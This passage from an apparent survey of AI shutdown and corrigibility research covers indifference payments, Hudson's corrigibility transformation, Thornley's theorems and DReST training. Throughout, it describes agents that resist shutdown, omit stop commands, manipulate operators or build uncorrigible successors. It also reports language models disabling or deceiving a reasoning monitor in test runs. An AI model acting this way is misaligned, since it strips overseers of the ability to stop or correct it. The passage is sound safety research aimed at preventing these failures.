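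The most serious defect concerns machines and programs that the agent creates. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that adding a stop command reduces normal reward by 0.01, and that without it, the machinery would keep running after someone presses the shutdown button and cause damage valued at −1,000 under the shutdown objective.

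| | Normal objective | Shutdown objective | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop command | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Without stop command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction grows to cover the damage, so the agent leaves out the stop command. Theorem 6 of the paper shows that this happens however small the saving and however large the damage. For the same reason, an agent that can rewrite its own code would not keep its shutdown function. Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown objective, which increases the correction whenever the agent makes shutdown go worse.

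### Arranging a press after bad news

The condition "no press" in the formula also gives the agent an incentive to have the button pressed when its reward would otherwise be low. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected reward is 5. It can also build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward given no press is 10. The correction guarantees the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm.

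The agent has arranged for its payment to be calculated only from the good outcomes, without changing the coin. An agent that cannot reach its button might do the same by committing itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointing outcome, so that its programmers switch it off.

Fixing the weights of the two objectives does not solve this. Arbital describes an agent that gives 75% weight to its normal objective, conditional on the button not being pressed, and 25% to its shutdown objective, conditional on the button being pressed. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. It would then act as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

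A better repair replaces the condition with an intervention. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, asks what would happen if something outside the agent's influence set the button to "not pressed", and separately what would happen if it set the button to "pressed". In the notation of *Human Control*, the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no press)] + E[R_S | do(press)]

where R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards, and "do" means that the calculation fixes the button's position and leaves its causes unchanged. The arm no longer helps, because the coin still lands tails half the time when the button is fixed at "not pressed". The stop command is now worth adding, since it costs 0.01 in the first term and saves 1,000 in the second. Arbital's reservation is that the agent ignores real connections between the button and other events, and so may misjudge the world it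 is in.

### Holtman's balancing term

Holtman adapts the payment to an agent that receives a reward at every step. The agent earns R_N before the press and R_S after it. At the step when the press takes effect, it also receives

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world at that moment, apart from the agent's reward function. V_N(x) is the future reward, measured by R_N, that an agent with the normal reward function would get from x, and V_S(x) is the corresponding value for an agent with the shutdown reward function. In the car factory, the agent with this term never lobbied at any level of influence tested. It built petrol cars until people pressed the button after the sixth step, and then switched to electric ones.

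The term depends on the state in which the press occurs, so it removes the incentive in the coin example. If the coin has landed tails, V_N(x) is 0 and the total after a press is also 0. The agent's expected reward if it builds the arm is therefore 5.

Holtman's design also gives the agent a reason to preserve its response to the button. Soares and colleagues treat the agent's objective as something outside the world that no event can alter, so their agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman argues that this partly explains their negative result, and makes the reward function part of the world's state. The agent evaluates all futures with its present reward function, but predicts its later actions from the reward function it will have by then.

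Suppose an agent with the proper shutdown rewards would earn 10 by building electric cars after a press. The balancing term deducts that 10, leaving 0. If the agent had let its shutdown rewards change so that it kept building petrol cars, it would earn −20 by its present standard and still lose the 10, leaving it 30 worse off. In the simulations, the agent declined such changes, but it was indifferent to one that raised the reward for petrol cars after the press from −2 to 0.5, because electric cars would still have earned more.

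The balancing term alone does not fix the building-site example. The uncontrolled machinery is part of x, so it lowers V_S(x) by 1,000 and raises the payment by the same amount. Holtman finds that richer environments need more measures, including a second correction term, and reports a proof that the completed agent is corrigible in a large set of possible worlds. Holtman claims that this design meets all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, but adds in the paper's second version that an agent can meet them all and still be less corrigible than people would like.

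The incentive to preserve the reward function is also limited. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying to delay the button press. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars. But a penalty that large could lead an agent in a richer world to devote extensive resources to protection against remote hazards such as meteorites. It also makes the agent easy to blackmail, since it would be better off giving in to even an implausible threat to alter its reward function.

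### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) rewards the agent, when it chooses an action, for what that action would achieve if the agent could refuse shutdown. This replaces compensation after the button is pressed. The method covers any change to the agent's goal, which Hudson calls an update, and treats shutdown as one kind of update. The designer specifies which channels, such as a particular button, may deliver updates.

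The construction has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to reject updates. Every action now comes in two versions, one that rejects any update arriving during the action and one that accepts it.
2. For each action, predict the total discounted reward under the original goal if the agent rejects updates now and continues to pursue that goal.
3. Use this prediction as the reward for both versions of the action, and set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only this immediate reward.
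4. Add a small bonus δ to the version that accepts updates.

In the running example with δ = 0.5, the values are:

| Action | Original goal, reject | Original goal, accept | Transformed goal, reject | Transformed goal, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| PREVENT | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| PRESS | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent would work and refuse to shut down. Under the transformed goal, it works and accepts shutdown.

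Each part of the design is necessary. Without the option to reject, the predictions would be 5.5 for LEAVE and 9 for PREVENT, and even an agent that looked only one step ahead would disable the button. With the option, disabling the button only wastes a step. A discount factor of 0 removes the agent's reason to keep its goal for later, while the prediction still takes long-term consequences into account. The bonus makes the agent choose not to use the option to reject. It does not encourage the agent to seek updates, because the agent receives it for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

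The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot raise the reward by tampering with the calculation during the action.

Theorem 3.1 covers every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the agent has. The transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would be the same if updates through the designated channels had no effect on its goal. Until the first update request, the agent also scores as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. This second result assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Hudson also proves that the result extends to POMDPs in which the agent can see its own goal, and that the agent will let an operator interrupt an action partway through.

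The transformed goal ranks LEAVE, PREVENT and PRESS as a payment of 10 does, with the same gaps between them, so it shares some of the payment's defects. The agent would not give up 0.1 to mend a broken button, and would disable a working one to gain 0.01. Hudson acknowledges that interference has to leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect of something else. But the agent does not benefit from arranging a press after bad news, because its prediction includes the bad outcomes.

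Hudson adds a penalty for creating a successor agent that does not accept updates, and sets it higher than any possible gain from doing so. This works in the model because the designer has a complete list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests the list could, in the short term, consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But a capable agent might have many other ways to delegate its work.

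### Testing the transformation

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch task of Leike and colleagues. An agent must cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile shuts it down with probability 0.9 unless the agent has pressed a button that disables that tile. One tile is a designated channel, and the agent should accept shutdown from it and disable only the other.

When both tiles were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible with a 90% signal. The figure was 6% for a standard learning algorithm and 9% for one that received a large reward for shutting down. Agents that could not refuse a shutdown disabled the designated tile, the equivalent of PREVENT, in 62.5% of runs.

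In the second experiment, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggers an update to a policy that collects only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted updates 95% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for the standard algorithm. A large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but the rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. The reward also led agents to ignore ripe fruit next to them and look for supervised fruit.

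The third experiment gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected this intention. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about as often as before, and the monitor caught nearly all of it.

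This last result is weak evidence for the theory because the models may have just followed the prompt, which told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". The grid experiments test the method more directly because they train agents on the transformed rewards, but the agents are small and the designated channel is easy to identify. Hudson leaves training a language model on a transformed goal to future work.

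### Shutdown instructability

An agent can be indifferent to its button and still leave the human unable to use it well. *Human Control* makes this precise with a model in which the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. The human's utility is 0 at a neutral level. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
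- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

The paper's example is a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. It could break the first condition by opening a new window after the user closes the old one, and the second by talking her out of leaving. It could break the third by making itself so indispensable that stopping it would do her serious harm.

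Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0 (Proposition 6). When continuing would be worse for her than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent stops, so she gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, she does at least as well as she would after a shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore no lower than if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0.

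Obedience and vigilance also protect a human whose values change. The paper calls an agent non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with it as she would if it shut down, even after such a change. Theorem 14 shows that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A chatbot that manipulated its user but correctly worked out when she would want it to stop could serve her present values well, yet it would fail her if she came to care mainly about being obeyed.

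Utility indifference produces this kind of agent only under four further assumptions (Proposition 16):

- Acting as though no press will come leaves the human vigilant.
- After acting in that way, the agent is still able to obey.
- Every instruction has some chance of occurring.
- Shutdown never leaves the human below the neutral level.

Even then, the result guarantees obedience only to requests that actually occur, not to those the human might have made in other circumstances. The building-site agent violates the second assumption because it has created machinery it cannot stop. Causal indifference secures full obedience, and requires only that some obedient policy exists and that the assumptions about vigilance and caution hold.

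The assumption about vigilance can fail under both methods. In the paper's counterexample, the agent earns a little extra reward by manipulating the human, who is equally likely to want it on or off. Manipulation sometimes stops her from requesting a shutdown she wants. Both kinds of indifferent agent are indifferent to whether she makes the request, so they manipulate her for the extra reward and then obey whatever she says. Her expected utility is −1/4, lower than the 0 she would get from switching the agent off at once. Indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the button, but not other motives to influence the human. Hudson's transformation has the same gap, and Hudson leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal.

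*Human Control* also proposes an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to all three conditions. The algorithm is sound almost by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could give it to the agent directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button. The paper suggests approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the agent's plans in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Some existing methods will probably fall short, according to the paper, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

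## Objectives that depend on how long the agent runs

With an indifference method, the agent still compares short runs with long ones, and a compensating reward makes them equally good. A designer can instead change the objective so that it excludes everything after a deadline, leaves short and long runs unranked against each other, or makes shutdown the goal.

### Deadlines

Suppose that only the rewards from the first N steps count in the running example. After the first step, an agent that keeps working can earn at most

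A = 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(N−2) = 10 × (1 − 0.9^(N−1))

LEAVE is then worth 1 + 0.45A and PREVENT 0.9A, so the agent disables the button when A is above about 2.22.

| Deadline N | Later reward A | LEAVE | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| 4 steps | 2.71 | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| 10 steps | 6.13 | 3.76 | 5.51 |
| none | 10 | 5.50 | 9 |

A deadline limits, but does not eliminate, an agent's motive to disable the button. With a deadline of N steps, an agent that does not discount would give up at most p(N − 1) units of reward to avoid a press of probability p. Without a deadline, that amount grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the chance of a press is 1% and disabling the button means giving up one unit of reward, the agent will not disable it under any deadline of up to 100 steps.

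The motive also weakens as the deadline approaches. An agent with a ten-step deadline disables the button if it faces the choice at the start, but not if it faces the choice with three steps left.

Once the deadline has passed, every action is worth 0, so the agent has no reason either to resist shutdown or to obey a request for it. A shutdown timer, which David Dalrymple suggested in 2022, instead makes the agent prefer to be off after a set time. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues think a timer would help, but they doubt that any duration is both long enough for capable work and short enough to be safe. In the running example, even four steps is too long to be safe.

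### Thornley's three theorems

A short deadline and a low discount factor both make an agent safer by making it care less about the future. Thornley proves that this trade-off between safety and concern for the future is not limited to agents that maximise discounted reward. His theorems concern any trained agent with beliefs and preferences about trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) and lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories).

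The First Theorem covers a choice among LEAVE, PREVENT and PRESS in which the action changes only the probability of a press, so interference costs nothing. It assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available (option set independence);
- it predicts its own next choice and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions (backward induction);
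- it does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button;
- it is indifferent when probability moves between outcomes it is indifferent between;
- its preferences are transitive, so that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z;
- it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed always chooses PREVENT, and one that prefers it pressed always chooses PRESS, because each action makes the agent's preferred outcome more likely.

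This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which means that the agent either ranks one of any two lotteries above the other or treats them as equally good. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, anything better than X is also better than Y, and anything worse than X is also worse than Y.

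In Thornley's example, an agent discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Pairing each of the six possible short runs with each of the six long runs gives 36 pairs. The agent can lack a preference between a given short run and at most one long run, so it can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it stops.

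The Third Theorem allows interference to have a cost. It assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness, and represents the agent's success at each step by a number, its utility. The agent must be indifferent between trajectories with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown. It must also be patient in the following sense, where i is its utility at an earlier step and j its utility at a later one:

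- it would accept i − e instead of i in order to get j + ke instead of j;
- it would turn down i + e if that meant getting j − le instead of j.

Here e is the amount at stake at the earlier step, and k and l measure how much later utility outweighs it. The theorem establishes that the agent then has at least one of two preferences. It may prefer "i − e, then j + ke" to "i, then shutdown", which means it sacrifices e to avoid shutdown. Or it may prefer "i, then shutdown" to "i + e, then j − le", which means it sacrifices e to bring shutdown about.

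The proof compares "i, then j" with "i, then shutdown". By completeness, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. If it prefers to continue, patience and transitivity imply that it makes the sacrifice to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, they imply that it makes the sacrifice to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

For instance, a moderately patient fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If finding no facts before a shutdown makes no difference to it, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step. This preference requires only a discount factor γ above 0.495. An agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as many as 99 facts.

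### Looking for an assumption to break

The theorems help a designer because an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. Indifference payments violate option set independence. A designer could also train the agent to dislike interfering with its button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could verify the result. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and still build a decoy button or talk its operators out of pressing the real one. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

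Thorstad objects that the First Theorem omits the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to, because its preference changes once someone has asked. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request gives the agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about human wishes will also distinguish complying with a request from defying it, so it violates the assumption that interference does not matter in itself.

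Both effects require the agent to care at least somewhat about what people want. Thorstad argues that an agent that doesn't do everything people want may still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, so anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe must argue separately that the agent would ignore the warning. This is a fair criticism of that use of the theorem, but it helps less with Thornley's engineering problem of keeping an agent from resisting shutdown even if training has given it bad goals.

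### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness. He wants designers to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, or POST for short:

- between many pairs of trajectories in which shutdown comes at the same time, the agent has a preference;
- between two trajectories in which shutdown comes at different times, it never has one.

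Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. The fact-discovering agent would always choose five facts over four if both runs were short or both were long. It would choose at random between a short run with five facts and a long run with either four or a hundred.

The agent's lack of preference between short and long runs is different from indifference. Suppose it were indifferent between a short run with three facts and each of two long runs, one with three facts and one with four. It would then have to be indifferent between the two long runs, but it prefers four facts to three. Decision theorists call this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap, and call preferences with such gaps incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, so one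 Bellman equation can't describe the agent's choices. The agent has a separate ranking for each running time.

### Choosing when shutdown is uncertain

Outside simple test environments, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. Its actions make early or late shutdown more or less likely, and POST by itself does not determine how it should choose between such gambles. Thornley first addressed this by adding a condition called timestep dominance. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called Neutrality. Suppose two options have the same set of possible running times. If one option is at least as good as the other for every running time, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how likely each option makes each running time.

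To apply this to the running example, let PREVENT reduce the chance of a press to 1% instead of 0, and let PRESS raise it to 99% instead of 100%:

| Action | Chance of a press | Reward if stopped after the first step | Reward if it runs forever | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 50% | 1 | 10 | 5.50 |
| PREVENT | 1% | 0 | 9 | 8.91 |
| PRESS | 99% | 0 | 9 | 0.09 |

LEAVE is better by 1 whether or not the agent is stopped, so a neutral agent works and ignores the button. An agent that maximised expected reward would disable it.

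With the original probabilities, the condition would not apply, because PREVENT would rule out an early stop and LEAVE would not, so the two would not cover the same running times. The agent might then choose between them at random. Thornley and colleagues reply that a competent agent never considers any running time impossible. If it did, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that running time.

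They also argue that an agent that satisfies POST should have no preference between gambles that share only some of their running times. Suppose an agent earns money for its user, S marks a short run and L a long one, and three cases are equally likely:

| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 S | $3 S | $3 S |
| B | $2 S | $2 S | $5 L |
| C | $1 S | $4 L | $4 L |
| D | $3 L | $3 L | $3 L |
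| E | $5 S | $2 L | $2 L |
| F | $4 S | $4 S | $1 L |

A does better than B in the first two cases, and in the third the agent can't compare them. Thornley and colleagues conclude that the agent should still have no preference between A and B, because the same reasoning that favours A would also make it prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A, which is a circle. They conclude the same about the other five pairs.

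The remaining step is the principle that an agent with no preference between a short and a long run shouldn't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues imagine an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which free flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Suppose an agent chose at random between short and long runs when it could choose freely, but gave something up to shift the odds when it couldn't. It could avoid that loss by changing how it made the free choice. Thornley and colleagues expect training for competence to remove such waste, though they call the argument "somewhat speculative".

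### What Neutrality leaves open

Neutrality keeps an agent from interfering with the button only if interfering would make the agent worse off. Like an agent with an indifference payment, a neutral agent would disable a working button for a small gain and would not give up anything to repair a broken one.

The condition does not settle which action to choose when one is better for a short run and another for a long run. The larger job from the discussion of indifference payments, for example, earns nothing in the first step but an extra 1.5 in the second if the agent is still running. The ordinary job yields 1 if the agent is stopped and 10 if it isn't, while the larger job yields 0 or 10.35. Thornley has a stronger condition for such cases, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each running time is. If the agent gave both running times equal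 weight, the ordinary job would be worth 5.5 and the larger one about 5.18, so it would take the ordinary job even if a press were very unlikely.

POST also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. In the online discussion of the paper by Cullen and colleagues, a defender of the proposal acknowledges that it gives no guarantee against this, but argues that exact copies would be neutral too, that training a capable agent without this property would be hard, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing from people who might shut it down. The last point makes such an attempt easier to catch if secrecy requires a sacrifice, but it offers no protection when creating the new agent takes little effort and nobody is watching.

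### A reward that changes with repetition

An ordinary reward function would teach an agent to choose whichever running time pays best. Thornley and colleagues therefore use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same short task many times, and the reward for ending with a particular running time falls the more often the agent has already chosen it. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

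λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- n is the number of earlier episodes with the same running time;
- k is the number of running times available;
- m is the most that the agent could have collected in that running time;
- λ is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments.

Suppose there are two running times and the agent always collects the best coin available, so that c/m = 1. If it chooses short, short, long, long, it earns:

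| Episode | Running time | Earlier uses n | Exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | short | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | long | 0 | −1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | long | 1 | −0.5 | 1.05 |

Two long and two short runs earn a total of 4.11, while four long runs earn 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, a total of 3.70. The agent cannot tell which episode it is in, so it cannot plan a sequence that balances the two lengths. It does best by choosing each running time with probability 0.5, which earns 4.01 on average. Over 64 episodes, random choice earns about 66.9, while always choosing the same length earns about 18.8. Within each running time, the agent still earns most by collecting the best coin. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the expected total chooses each running time with equal probability and collects the best coin within each.

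Training an agent to choose its running time at random is meant to make it accept shutdown. It need not make the agent choose at random whether to resist, because the options differ between training and deployment. In training, each option fixes the running time. In deployment, both resisting and allowing shutdown leave every running time possible, so an agent that has learned Neutrality favours whichever option requires the smaller sacrifice.

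### Results on small grids

The main test grid has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent moves onto a button that delays shutdown. The best it can collect in four steps is the coin worth 2, but in eight it can reach the coin worth 3.

Thornley and colleagues score agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the running time it has chosen. The Neutrality score measures how random its choice of running time is. It is the Shannon entropy of that choice,

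−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

which, for two running times, is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. This score is distinct from the Neutrality condition on gambles.

Twenty agents each trained for 131,072 short episodes with a tabular version of REINFORCE, ten with the DReST reward and ten with an ordinary one. The ordinary agents scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. A Neutrality score of 0.20 is roughly what an agent gets by choosing one of two running times 97% of the time. The DReST agents scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

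The formula divides by m, which a designer may not know for a complex task. In another grid, the researchers left out this division and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10, and a lower λ would widen that range. At a score of 0.5, an agent still chooses the less favoured running time with a probability of about 11%. An approximate m may therefore be enough, provided that an agent that chooses this unevenly still satisfies the Neutrality condition.

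### Neural networks and language models

In those experiments, each agent learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

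The DReST agents were also better at collecting coins for their chosen running time, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written tasks. In one task, the model could stop after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or stop after 100,000 and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewarded it for choosing at random between the analyses scoring 5 and 9 and avoiding the other two. On new kinds of task, all four models nearly always chose the better option for the running time they had chosen, and their choice of running time was far more random than before fine-tuning.

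A separate test used gambles, which the training had not included. In one task, a model had a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its legal brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case the brief would score 9. It could spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the brief would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whenever shutdown comes. An agent that maximises its expected score would choose the script, as it would choose PREVENT, but Neutrality rules out both. A second set of gambles offered smaller gains in expected score.

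| Model | Neutrality score, ordinary → DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary → DReST | Same, when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.995 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 0.998 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 0.990 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 0.993 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

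These figures come from an update of 7 October 2026. Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their earlier language-model results, so they reran the experiments with the order randomised and with larger models.

DReST moved all four models in the intended direction, but on the main test each still gave up reward to influence how long it would run about two thirds of the time or more, which a neutral agent would never do. So far, learning to choose randomly between known running times has carried over only weakly to gambles, where the running time is uncertain. Results look better on the test with small gains, but the researchers added that test after noticing that DReST had its largest effect where the gain was low.

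Cullen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that DReST also made the models more erratic in general. When an action improved the score without lowering it for any running time, the models still took it in 95% to 100% of cases. General randomness would move rates towards 50%, but Qwen's and Granite's rates fell below 50% in the small-gain test. Sampling more randomly from the untrained Qwen model changed its rate by at most about two percentage points before many answers became unreadable. However, none of these settings made it as random as DReST did, so the comparison is incomplete.

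The models almost never gave anything up to bring shutdown forward, but neither did models with ordinary training. A model that maximised its expected score would usually have no reason to. The models only wrote down a choice in a hypothetical task, and Cullen and colleagues leave tests of agents that operate computers to future work.

They hope that POST will be easier to teach than good goals, partly because an agent's running time is easy to observe and so easy to reward accurately. Running time is easy to observe on a grid, but it may be harder to observe when an agent is spread over several systems. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of interruption, that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

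### The price of ignoring running time

Thorstad argues that the Usefulness score does not reflect a serious loss. On the main test grid of Thornley and colleagues, an agent that always delays shutdown collects a coin worth 3. A DReST agent collects 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5, yet both have perfect Usefulness. If the coin worth 3 were instead worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable.

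He compares the neutral agent to a tax evader who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. The evader overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each possible running time, but ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

This could matter for a robot with a low battery. Suppose recharging takes one step that the robot could otherwise spend working, and a flat battery counts as shutdown. For any given running time, the robot delivers more if it skips the recharge, so a neutral robot skips it and soon shuts down. Its owner could reward recharging as part of the task, which would make it worthwhile for every running time. But the owner would have to do this for every kind of maintenance the robot should perform.

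The tax evader makes a mistake because he cares about going to jail. The neutral agent's designers have trained it not to care when it stops, so its choices are consistent with its preferences, and the objection is really about what is lost by training it this way. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from what people ordinarily mean by the word. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test it. Part of the loss on the grid may not carry over to deployment, because an agent that cannot directly select its running time does not have to choose between running times at random. The robot's flat battery would remain a problem, since it results from the Neutrality condition itself.

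Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies it. Whether the loss is justified depends on how the agent is used. An office assistant that fails to request more time for a report causes a small loss. An agent in charge of critical equipment might need to keep running to protect people nearby.

### Agents whose goal is to be off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) that designers give an agent the goal of shutting itself down and make useful work the means to that goal. Such an agent would have no motive to keep itself running. But it would do no work if it could shut itself down at once, so the designer has to prevent it from doing so until it has finished its task. The same is true of an agent given the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues suggested.

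Suppose an agent receives 1 for each step in the off state and 0 while running, so a permanent shutdown is worth 10 when it begins. In the running example, PRESS is worth 9, LEAVE 4.5 and PREVENT 0. Now suppose the designer removes PRESS and the operators promise to switch the agent off after five steps of useful work. At the start, the promised shutdown is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9.

Thornley and colleagues warn that such an agent might misbehave to get itself shut down, the danger that Soares and colleagues raised. If the operators react to dangerous behaviour within two steps, provoking them is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the agent does harm instead of working. The faster the operators react, the stronger this incentive becomes. The agent in this example prefers to work only if getting switched off through misbehaviour takes longer than finishing the task.

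Thornley and colleagues also warn that the agent might do serious harm to prevent anyone from ever turning it back on. If the operators restart it with probability 0.1 after each step in the off state, and it then runs forever, being switched off is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, compared with 10 if the shutdown is permanent. On entering the off state, the agent would therefore give up as much as 4.7 to make the shutdown permanent.

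The operators could respond to misbehaviour with a hand-back instead of a shutdown. If a human took control for ten steps and the agent then had to complete its five steps of work, provoking the operators would be worth only 0.9¹⁷ × 10, or about 1.7, and the agent would prefer to work from the start. But the operators would then have to keep the agent running after it misbehaved, which is when they would have the most reason to switch it off.

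## Ranking obedience above the task

A designer can also penalise the agent directly for disabling its button. In the running example, PREVENT is worth 9 and LEAVE 5.5, so any penalty above 3.5 makes LEAVE the better choice. The penalty need not be accurate, unlike an off reward or an indifference payment. A penalty of 100 lowers PREVENT to −91, but LEAVE stays at 5.5 and PRESS at 0, so the agent still works and has no reason to cause a press.

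### Penalties and strict priorities

The penalty must exceed the most the agent could gain by disobeying. If work yields a reward of 3 per step instead of 1, the gain from PREVENT rises from 3.5 to 10.5. With the original reward and γ = 0.99, the gain is 48.5. If the reward per step always lies between 0 and B, no plan is worth more than B/(1 − γ), so a penalty above that amount is large enough in every situation. No fixed penalty is large enough in every situation if the task reward has no upper limit.

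Under a strict priority, the agent has one reward for obedience and another for the task, and uses the task reward only to break ties in obedience. This is a lexicographic order, like the letter-by-letter ordering of words in a dictionary. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) gives a procedure for MDPs that finds all the policies that are best for the first reward, then chooses among them by the second, and so on for any further rewards. If the obedience reward is −1 for disabling the button and 0 otherwise, the procedure eliminates PREVENT at the first stage and chooses LEAVE over PRESS at the second.

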